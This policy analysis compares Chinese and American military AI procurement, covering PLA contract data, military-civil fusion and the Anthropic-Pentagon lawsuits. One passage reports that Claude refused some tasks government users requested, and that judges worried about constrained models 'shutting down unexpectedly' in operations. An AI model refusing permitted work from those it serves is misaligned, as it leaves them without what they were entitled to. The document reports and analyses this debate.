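China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property. The American government has strong powers too. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the president can make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders.

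The United States and China differ more in what a company can do if it objects. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and sued, winning one ruling and losing another. No Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have refused the PLA. They may all agree, or some may have declined quietly.

The example of DJI, the Chinese drone maker, suggests that a Chinese company can set some limits on military use of its products. In 2022 it suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine so that neither army would use its drones in combat. But this limit applied to foreign armies, and McFaul and Bresnick have seen PLA procurement documents for DJI drones.

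The PLA can use many AI models without the developer's consent. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). A PLA unit can download one of Alibaba's Qwen models and run it without Alibaba knowing, whereas the Pentagon needs a contract to use the best models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

So the PLA's easier access comes largely from Chinese developers' commercial strategy of releasing open-weight models, not from the state's power over companies. That strategy may not last. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that government support has played a substantial part in the success of these models but may not continue. Developers also have trouble making money from models they give away. If they stopped publishing their best models, the PLA would need their cooperation to get them, and the Party's authority would matter much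 more.

### How military–civil fusion began

For almost fifty years, Chinese leaders have tried to bring the military and civilian economies closer together. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced a policy that encouraged state-owned defence firms to make civilian and dual-use goods, so that they would help the civilian economy and become more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the phrase "military–civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made military–civil fusion a national strategy.

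Under Xi, technology was also supposed to pass from civilian companies to the military. McFaul and colleagues identify two main aims in his policy. The first is to let the PLA draw on the whole economy's technology and resources. The second is to have private companies compete with the state-owned groups for military contracts, which reflects long-standing frustration with those groups because they have often been inefficient.

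Fusion requires ministries, provinces, companies and the armed forces to cooperate, though each has its own budget and interests. So in 2017 the Party set up a Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, chaired by Xi. The commission was supposed to have enough authority to overrule a ministry that refused to share a laboratory or a province that protected a local arms factory.

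McFaul and colleagues find it unclear why Chinese officials later used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less while keeping the policy's goals. One likely reason is that the US government used the phrase to justify restrictions. Companies that boasted about their part in the policy gave US officials evidence for restricting them.

The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, call for an "integrated national strategic system" instead. Under the proposals, the armed forces and civilian authorities would coordinate their planning and share resources, and advanced industries and new kinds of military capability would strengthen each other. This is very close to what Xi meant by fusion.

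### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The most detailed public evidence on whether military-civil fusion works comes from the 2025 CSET study. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported any AI-enabled or autonomous technology, including language models, drones, logistics systems and virtual reality. They used language models to extract the details from the notices and checked a sample by hand.

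The notices name 1,560 winning organisations. McFaul and colleagues attributed subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. They sorted these by how each described itself, and called a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it reported no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organisations with at least two contracts | Total disclosed value | Average value |
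|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. This is good evidence that the PLA buys AI from companies other than its traditional suppliers, and it is why some people describe China's military AI industry as mostly private.

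Although 243 of the 338 organisations were nontraditional vendors, they received 26 per cent of the disclosed value that went to the group, while the 40 state-owned enterprises received about 63 per cent. State-owned groups and research institutions with defence ties also held 11 of the top 15 places by number of contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and CETC won 90.

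The top nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Other leading ones were PIESAT, which sells satellite data and combat simulations, and JOUAV, which makes drones. The leading vendors did not include the companies that build China's best general-purpose models. Most of the other nontraditional vendors were small. Of the 214 companies with less than $10 million in registered capital (the amount shareholders have promised to invest), 208 were nontraditional vendors. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors started after 2010.

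Some of these companies also have closer ties to the state than the label suggests. Executives of iFlytek, which helped the government with surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, ultimately owned iFlytek Digital. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, took large investments from two regional governments, and its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute. Tengden's sale is still striking because state-owned groups used to supply all of the PLA's complete weapons systems.

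Ordinary universities won contracts too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates false targets for testing drones. At least some of this work had a clear military use and wasn't basic research.

McFaul and colleagues also compared how often each type of supplier won when it bid. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions won 61 per cent of the time and state-owned enterprises 63 per cent. These rates seem to contradict the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition, but each notice lists only the three best bids, and the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least twice. It would therefore leave out a company that bid ten times and never won.

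### What the award notices leave out

McFaul and colleagues think the public notices almost certainly underestimate how much AI the PLA buys, because they exclude classified contracts. Nobody outside the Chinese system can say who wins the classified contracts. State-owned groups may win most of them, since these groups still build nearly all of China's major weapons. But a private company that wins a public contract can later get invitations to secret ones, so its public contracts may be only a small part of its military business.

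Just over a quarter of the notices don't give a value, and the rest add up to $535.5 million. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier developers had a combined ceiling of $800 million. These totals don't show whether China spends less on military AI, because the Chinese one excludes secret work and the Pentagon may not have spent everything its contracts allowed.

The notices also don't record whether the products work. A contract for a "decision-support system" might have produced software that officers use every day, or a prototype that nobody used after the demonstration. The number of contracts, like the number of GenAI.mil users, indicates activity but not military strength.

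It's also hard to say whether fusion caused the variety of suppliers, and McFaul and colleagues don't claim that it did. The PLA published 1,249 AI-related notices from May to December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023, but there is no similar dataset from before Xi's reforms. China's private technology industry grew enormously after 2000, and the PLA would probably have bought more from it under any policy.

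### What the PLA asks companies for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, in which the PLA described what it wanted before choosing a supplier. In one, the PLA asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it asked for software to find American ships and submarines, predict social unrest abroad, make deepfakes or recognise people by how they walk.

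Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and trying to attract companies that haven't worked with it before. They found no requests for major weapons. Small contracts with short deadlines are a sensible way to try an uncertain technology, and they resemble the flexible prototype agreements Bowne recommends to the Pentagon.

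A request can be an even weaker sign of ability than a contract, because an army asks for what it doesn't have, and sometimes for things nobody can make. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA wants AI to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, summarising an article by the same three researchers, adds that the PLA has little combat experience. The PLA also lacks much of the data it would need to train military AI, such as the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons. Chinese companies can't supply this data because they don't have it either.

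### Whether DeepSeek and Alibaba work for the PLA

There is good evidence that the PLA wants to use models from China's frontier developers. McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. Another request was to use DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cybersecurity training system that could use DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack".

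In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bans companies from exporting to China, for research using Alibaba's Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B". The second name probably refers to a model that DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama. If so, the laboratory was planning to use an American company's open-weight model, but this wouldn't show that Meta works for the PLA.

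The same caution should apply to DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Other private companies won most of the contracts to build these tools. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a hardware company in the coal-mining province of Shanxi that has clearance for classified work. The PLA later barred it from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

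TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) also describes the use of DeepSeek in military vehicles, drones and decision systems. Chinese military researchers have praised the models because they need less computing power and run on Chinese chips. Others worry about leaks and about unstable advice, such as assigning too many targets. Some of this writing is unreliable. For example, researchers at a PLA academy said that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous machines and that V3 was more compact and would suit them better, although the two models have the same number of parameters.

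American officials go further and accuse the developers of knowingly helping the PLA. In June 2025 an unnamed senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. DeepSeek didn't respond. Liang met Xi at a symposium that February, but so did many other business leaders. The official may have had secret evidence, but the procurement documents alone don't establish that DeepSeek helped knowingly.

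The accusations against Alibaba are more specific. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused the company of helping the PLA with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the accusation "complete nonsense". In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. It said Alibaba was affiliated with the body that manages state-owned companies, and that it contributed to the defence industry through its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*).

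Alibaba sued in a federal court in California. It says it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the state-assets body. It accepts that it has to obey the ministry but points out that American companies operating in China do too, and argues in its petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate." The company also denied being part of any military–civil fusion strategy, according to *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), which reports that Baidu and the carmaker BYD rejected their listings as well. The article is from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but it quotes Alibaba directly.

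Alibaba has a good argument about the ministry, because a test that every company in a country meets can't identify the ones that help its army. Its denial is less reassuring, because Alibaba can truthfully say that it isn't a military company while PLA units run Qwen, and a company that secretly helped the PLA would presumably deny it too. Courts may not settle the factual question either. DJI lost its case against the Pentagon's list in 2025 and appealed, but a judge can uphold a listing without finding that a company builds weapons.

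Z.ai has faced similar treatment. As *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* notes, the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025. Officials said its research advanced China's military modernisation, and the company replied that the decision had no factual basis.

 Officials said that its research advanced China's military modernisation, and the company replied that the decision had no factual basis.

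### Whether fusion gives China an advantage

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that military-civil fusion speeds the flow of AI and other dual-use technology to the PLA. He accepts that companies and the state don't always want the same things, but thinks the Party is clearly in command, sets long-term goals and directs companies towards them. He counts the stability of this relationship among China's advantages and contrasts it with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

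The contrast between the United States and China is fair but incomplete. The Pentagon spent months replacing a model that its forces were using in a war, and a similar public dispute is hard to imagine in China. The PLA also gets help that doesn't appear in the procurement documents. According to The Decoder, the Chinese government uses subsidies and tax incentives to encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for military use.

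But Segal gives no data on how much technology reaches the PLA or how quickly. The Party's relationship with technology companies also hasn't always been stable. Its campaign against them, which began with Ant Group, lasted about two years and frightened many investors. A company that fears the Party may obey it, but may also invest less or avoid attention, neither of which would help the PLA in the long run.

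The history of fusion could be seen as a sign of failure, since Deng, Hu and Xi all announced versions of the policy, and leaders don't usually keep demanding something they already have. McFaul and colleagues describe the past decade's reforms as a mixed success, and say that private companies still face high barriers while state-owned groups remain sheltered from competition for major weapons. An employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained about the PLA's strict cost controls and long procurement cycles, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's website. The complaint comes from a single anonymous source, but American companies would find these problems familiar.

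Repetition is weak evidence by itself, though. Deng mainly wanted arms factories to make civilian goods, while Xi wants civilian technology in the armed forces, so China's leaders weren't simply repeating the same failed order. American leaders have also promised for decades to bring the Pentagon closer to commercial technology, from the Clinton administration's projects to Carter's speech at Stanford and Hegseth's strategy. The repetition probably shows that the work is difficult in both countries, not which country is doing it better.

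The contract data fit a modest version of Segal's view. Military-civil fusion or the growth of private industry has given the PLA many more suppliers for small AI projects, and open-weight models give those suppliers a capable model to start from. There is much less evidence that the PLA has turned these projects into better fighting forces. The United States has published more about its use of AI, including in combat, so the comparison is uneven. China could be further ahead than public documents suggest, or it could have thousands of prototypes that never left the laboratory.

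### How far the United States has come to resemble China

Asia Times observes that both countries increasingly depend on private companies for military advantage. The United States has also adopted some of the methods it criticises in China, where American officials would probably call them military–civil fusion. The US government owns part of Intel, technology executives have become Army officers, and the Pentagon wants a fund to invest in dual-use companies. Michael has threatened to use export controls against AI developers that don't cooperate.

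The American and Chinese governments both want quick access to the best civilian technology with few conditions. They differ more in what they can do to a company that refuses. The Pentagon punished Anthropic, but the company kept its other customers, criticised the government openly and argued its case before independent judges. Even Alibaba, a Chinese company, could use the same courts against the Pentagon. An American or Chinese company would be very unlikely to try to sue the PLA in Beijing for demanding too much.

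American companies also have more influence over the rules. They can lobby Congress, support candidates and object in newspapers the government doesn't control. These freedoms slow the Pentagon down when a developer objects, and the PLA may never face such a delay. The same freedoms also help people outside the government find out that a model is unreliable or that an agency is misusing it. A Chinese engineer who knew that a DeepSeek-based system gave bad targeting advice could report it to a superior, but telling the public would be much riskier.

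## Who decides when a developer and a military disagree

An American developer that objects to the Pentagon's terms can go to court, and in March 2026 Anthropic sued in two courts. Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but the judges disagreed about whether it may also declare that company a danger to national security.

### How the two sides fell out

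American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's contract prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for a new term that would let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Over several months Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but it kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare because it didn't believe Claude was safe for either purpose.

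The two sides had practical disagreements as well as this one of principle. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, so the Pentagon could point to actual refusals and not only to the possibility of one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides also disagreed about whether the contract barred the military from using Claude in an overseas operation already under way.

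In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all AI contracts include any-lawful-use terms. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept them. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Anthropic as a security risk and the second treats it as essential to security. Hegseth could have answered that Claude was dangerous with the restrictions and essential without them, but the threats look more like bargaining than a considered judgement about risk.

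On 26 February Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to make the designation and told the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to stop all commercial activity with the company. Trump's order affected many agencies with no military role, and Anthropic later named NASA and the National Endowment for the Arts among the defendants in its lawsuit.

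Hegseth made the formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, finding that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic received the notice by email a day later. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most. The timing mattered in court because Anthropic's supporters argued that officials had chosen the punishment before the reasons.

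### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that Congress wrote mainly to deal with hidden threats, such as a foreign intelligence service planting a back door in a router. Section 3252 of title 10, the part of American law on the armed forces, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems and tell contractors not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on such work.

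Section 4713 of title 41, on public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed the act a year after the government ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. The act covers more kinds of information technology, and any agency head can use it.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
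|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude a supplier | The defence secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any federal agency |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
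| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, the official has to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 also normally gives the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency head can act first if the need is urgent, as Hegseth did.

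Both laws cover what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. Neither lets a defence secretary forbid a company that makes tank parts from using Claude to write its advertisements. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went that far by telling contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic.

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have taken the milder step of winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, instead of using a law that agencies rarely invoke. But ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude completely, because Claude was also part of Palantir's software. To do that, the Pentagon needed some way to control what its contractors used, though it might have negotiated this with Palantir directly.

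According to the Clearinghouse, no other American company has received such a designation. Anthropic had to bring two cases about the same events because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go to one particular court. It filed both on 9 March.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case about section 3252, Trump's order and the ban on contractors, and on 26 March she temporarily blocked the government's measures. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that she saw nothing in the law to support what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way.

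The government feared that Anthropic might become a saboteur. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could review any model before deploying it, and that the company couldn't change the model afterwards, turn it off or see how the military was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes government lawyers arguing at a hearing on 30 July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware.

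Both arguments have some force because they concern different dangers. If Anthropic can't reach a model on a classified network, it can't switch the model off during a battle. But Anthropic trained the model, and no review can list every request the model will refuse. That opacity is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, since OpenAI's and Google's models are opaque too.

In her final 59-page ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She also found that the government had denied the company the fair process that the Fifth Amendment requires before the government takes something away, and had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions.

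Her evidence about motive was strong. Officials had publicly attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", and she concluded that they wanted to make an example of the company. She also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which she wrote was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The government could reply that an army at war may have to tolerate a risky tool until it has a replacement. This would explain why it kept using Claude for some months, but not why it would seek more work from a company it suspected of sabotage.

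Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. She also barred the government from enforcing its directives against the company. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his authority, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* adds that she denied some claims against agencies whose actions had been only tentative.

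She also wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so she did not give Anthropic a right to sell to the military on its own terms. She protected its freedom to criticise the government without being penalised, and protected its use restrictions only indirectly. A developer that turned down the Pentagon's terms without a public statement might find it harder to show that officials had punished it for speaking.

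### The Washington ruling

In the second case, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges refused on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

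Two of the three judges seemed sceptical of Anthropic at the hearing in May. Gregory Katsas said a model might not work as the government wanted, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges split the same way on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

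The main legal question was what Congress meant by a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that this describes hostile states and other bad actors, not a company that openly enforces its contract.

Katsas turned to dictionaries, where to "manipulate" can mean to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so he considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic controls how Claude works and declines to allow some uses, the definition could cover it.

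Katsas found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed this kind of risk if it stayed in military systems. He cited times when Claude had refused government users' requests, and Reuters quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. He thought courts should defer more to the Pentagon on national security.

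Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims that Lin had accepted a month earlier. He thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. He found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. He wrote that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

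The best part of this reasoning is its focus on consequences, since a commander whose software stops working has the same problem whether a spy or a safety researcher caused it. That is a reason to avoid depending on the software, but a customer can usually do so without declaring the supplier a security risk.

### The dissent

Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, based her dissent entirely on the meaning of the law. She thought Congress had written it against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had deceived nobody, since its restrictions were in a contract that the Pentagon had signed.

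She also explained that if enforcing a use restriction counts as manipulation, as it does under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce one poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. Every developer that keeps meaningful control over its models would then fit the definition as soon as the Pentagon found its restrictions unreasonable. OpenAI is one example, since it says it has full discretion over the safeguards that run each time the military uses its models. The Pentagon accepts those safeguards for now, but under the majority's reading a later defence secretary could treat them as a supply-chain risk.

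Lawyers normally read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, which favours Henderson's reading. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item, and that it used "any person" in this law but "an adversary" in the older one. Henderson's reading still seems more natural, because few people would say that a seller manipulates a product by openly refusing to provide a service. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks Congress's account of the threats it had in mind contradicts the dictionary definition.

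CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. The warning is unsurprising, since CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But Anthropic also had support from possible competitors and critics of big companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians all filed briefs on its side. The court listed one brief for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

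### Whether the rulings contradict each other

The two decisions about the statutes can both be right. Section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not, so the same company might fall under section 4713 but not section 3252.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin and Katsas came to opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions, but they were judging different measures. Katsas had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain, and a disagreement over contract terms is at least a plausible reason for doing that. Lin was also judging a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic and an order to every federal agency, and a dispute about autonomous weapons can't explain why an agency like the National Endowment for the Arts should stop using Claude.

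The narrower designation could still have wide effects. Lin struck down the broad ban on contractors, but Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A large contractor may find that easier than proving that no employee used Claude on military work. If many contractors stop, Hegseth will get much of the effect of the ban that Lin struck down.

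### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had disagreed about the process, and the law does allow a secretary to act first in an emergency. But the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove the product, so it is fair to question whether there was an emergency.

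A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties filed a brief supporting the request. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, both former national security advisers. According to an October DefenseScoop report (Vincent 2026), they called the designation a pretext because government officials had announced the punishment on social media before taking any administrative steps or writing a formal justification.

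The former officials also said the Pentagon had never explained why it should have mass domestic surveillance, or how it could lawfully carry it out. An any-lawful-use term already excludes any such surveillance that is illegal, so Anthropic's limit would have restricted the military further only if some of it is legal. In that case, the Pentagon was insisting on keeping the option.

They warned that the panel's ruling applies nationwide, because Congress gave this court sole jurisdiction. "No other court can revisit it," they wrote. That is slightly exaggerated, since Anthropic could still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

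In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic’s case, although full appeals courts rarely rehear cases. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and judges may be more reluctant to intervene when the subject is military equipment.

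The court had not decided by 20 November. One designation of Anthropic had been struck down, the other was still in force, and the government's earlier appeal in California was also pending. Congress was considering whether to forbid the government from designating companies over contract terms.

### What remains undecided

Like any customer, a military can refuse a supplier's terms, even reasonable ones. Amodei said so before he sued, and Lin agreed. It also seems clear that a developer can refuse a new contract term and lose the contract, since the Pentagon never carried out its threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act would allow the Pentagon to do so. Requiring a company to retrain a model or abandon its contract terms would demand much more than requiring it to fill military orders first.

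Judges still disagree about how far the government may go in punishing a developer that refuses. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, because of the penalties. The company was growing fast enough to absorb such losses, but a smaller developer might have given in on 27 February, and nobody would have learned whether the Pentagon's threat was legal.

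Timing also favours the government. The April ruling left the designation in force, and by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies' models. If Anthropic wins the rehearing, it will clear its name and may bid for military work again, but it can't force the Pentagon to use Claude again.

### What each view can claim from the case

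People who think the military should have AI for any lawful use can cite the D.C. Circuit's statement that elected leaders and their appointees should balance the risks, as well as the tasks that Claude refused. These points are much weaker support for Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on private dealings, neither of which made military operations more lawful or more reliable.

Supporters of developers' limits can claim that Anthropic kept both limits, survived, and persuaded one judge that the government had acted illegally. They can claim less about the effect on the military, which continued its work with other suppliers. The case also shows that a developer needs a lot of money and other customers to hold out for months against its own government.

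People who want the state to own its AI can point to the dispute as a reason for governments not to depend on private developers for important work. But owning the data centre would not have solved the problem. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse some requests, and a copy on the Pentagon's own computers would still have refused them. The Pentagon would have needed the model's weights and the right to retrain them.

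People who want military and civilian AI further apart can point to how quickly a disagreement about weapons threatened Anthropic's civilian business. If Anthropic had never sold to the military, it would have had no contract to dispute. But separation might not have protected it completely, because a government that considers a model essential can try to compel its developer even if the two have never worked together.

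### How the dispute might go in Europe and China

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon couldn't take the same form in Europe. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract, with no designation to challenge or regulator to appeal to.

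European governments also have powers over suppliers outside the AI Act. Under the EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement, a ministry can exclude a bidder it considers too unreliable for national security, even on the basis of secret evidence. The bidder can ask for a review. Governments can also set the directive aside to protect essential security interests.

The French government has an even stronger power. Since 2023, it has been able to requisition companies' services by decree when it sees a serious threat to the country. It might use this power against a developer such as Mistral in a war, but would probably find it hard to justify in an ordinary dispute over contract terms. A simpler option for the French military is to keep running the copies it has of Mistral's open-weight models.

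A European ministry that uses an American model could lose access to it on the US government's orders, even if the ministry and its supplier agree about military use. According to Constantin, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and developers in India lost access overnight.

A developer in China would have little chance of getting a court to hear a case like Anthropic's. Companies can sue government bodies under the Administrative Litigation Law, but the law excludes acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs. The PLA blacklists suppliers, as it did with the company that falsified its bidding documents. A supplier that wanted to return would presumably have to satisfy the PLA itself.

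A Chinese developer with doubts about a military project would do better to avoid refusing openly, and might instead say that its engineers were busy or its model was unsuitable. Officials could respond through the company's regulators, its Party cell or its state shareholders, and outsiders might never hear of the disagreement. If the model is open-weight, the developer may not get the chance to object.

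## How governments and companies can tighten or loosen the ties

Governments and companies decide how closely they work together on AI, and they can change that through a clause in one contract, a new law, an order to a supplier or an agreement between countries. Most of these tools can either tighten or loosen the ties, depending on who uses them.

### Contract terms

Contracts are usually the fastest way to tighten or loosen the ties. A defence ministry and a developer can agree on what the military may do with a model, who runs it and how either side can end the agreement. The Pentagon uses terms that allow any lawful use to get fuller access to developers' models, while developers use restrictions to keep some distance from the military. OpenAI and the Pentagon added their ban on some domestic surveillance within days of public criticism, much faster than a legislature would normally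 act. But a contract binds only its signatories, and a later defence secretary or chief executive can ask for different terms.

A legislature can strengthen one side's bargaining position without writing the contract. For example, contractors often restrict the technical data that a military needs to repair or change what it has bought, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would make them justify such restrictions. Lawmakers probably had aircraft and vehicles in mind. An AI developer would fight much harder over its model weights than a manufacturer would over a repair manual, but a similar rule for AI might at least get the Pentagon more of a developer's test results.

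### Purchasing rules and testing standards

The Pentagon and Congress can also set rules for all suppliers. A common standard can bring in new companies if they have to meet it only once, or keep small ones out if meeting it costs too much. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification is expensive enough that the Senate committee wants grants to help small businesses pay for it.

Congress sets many of these rules in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it passes every year. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, examines the most important ones.

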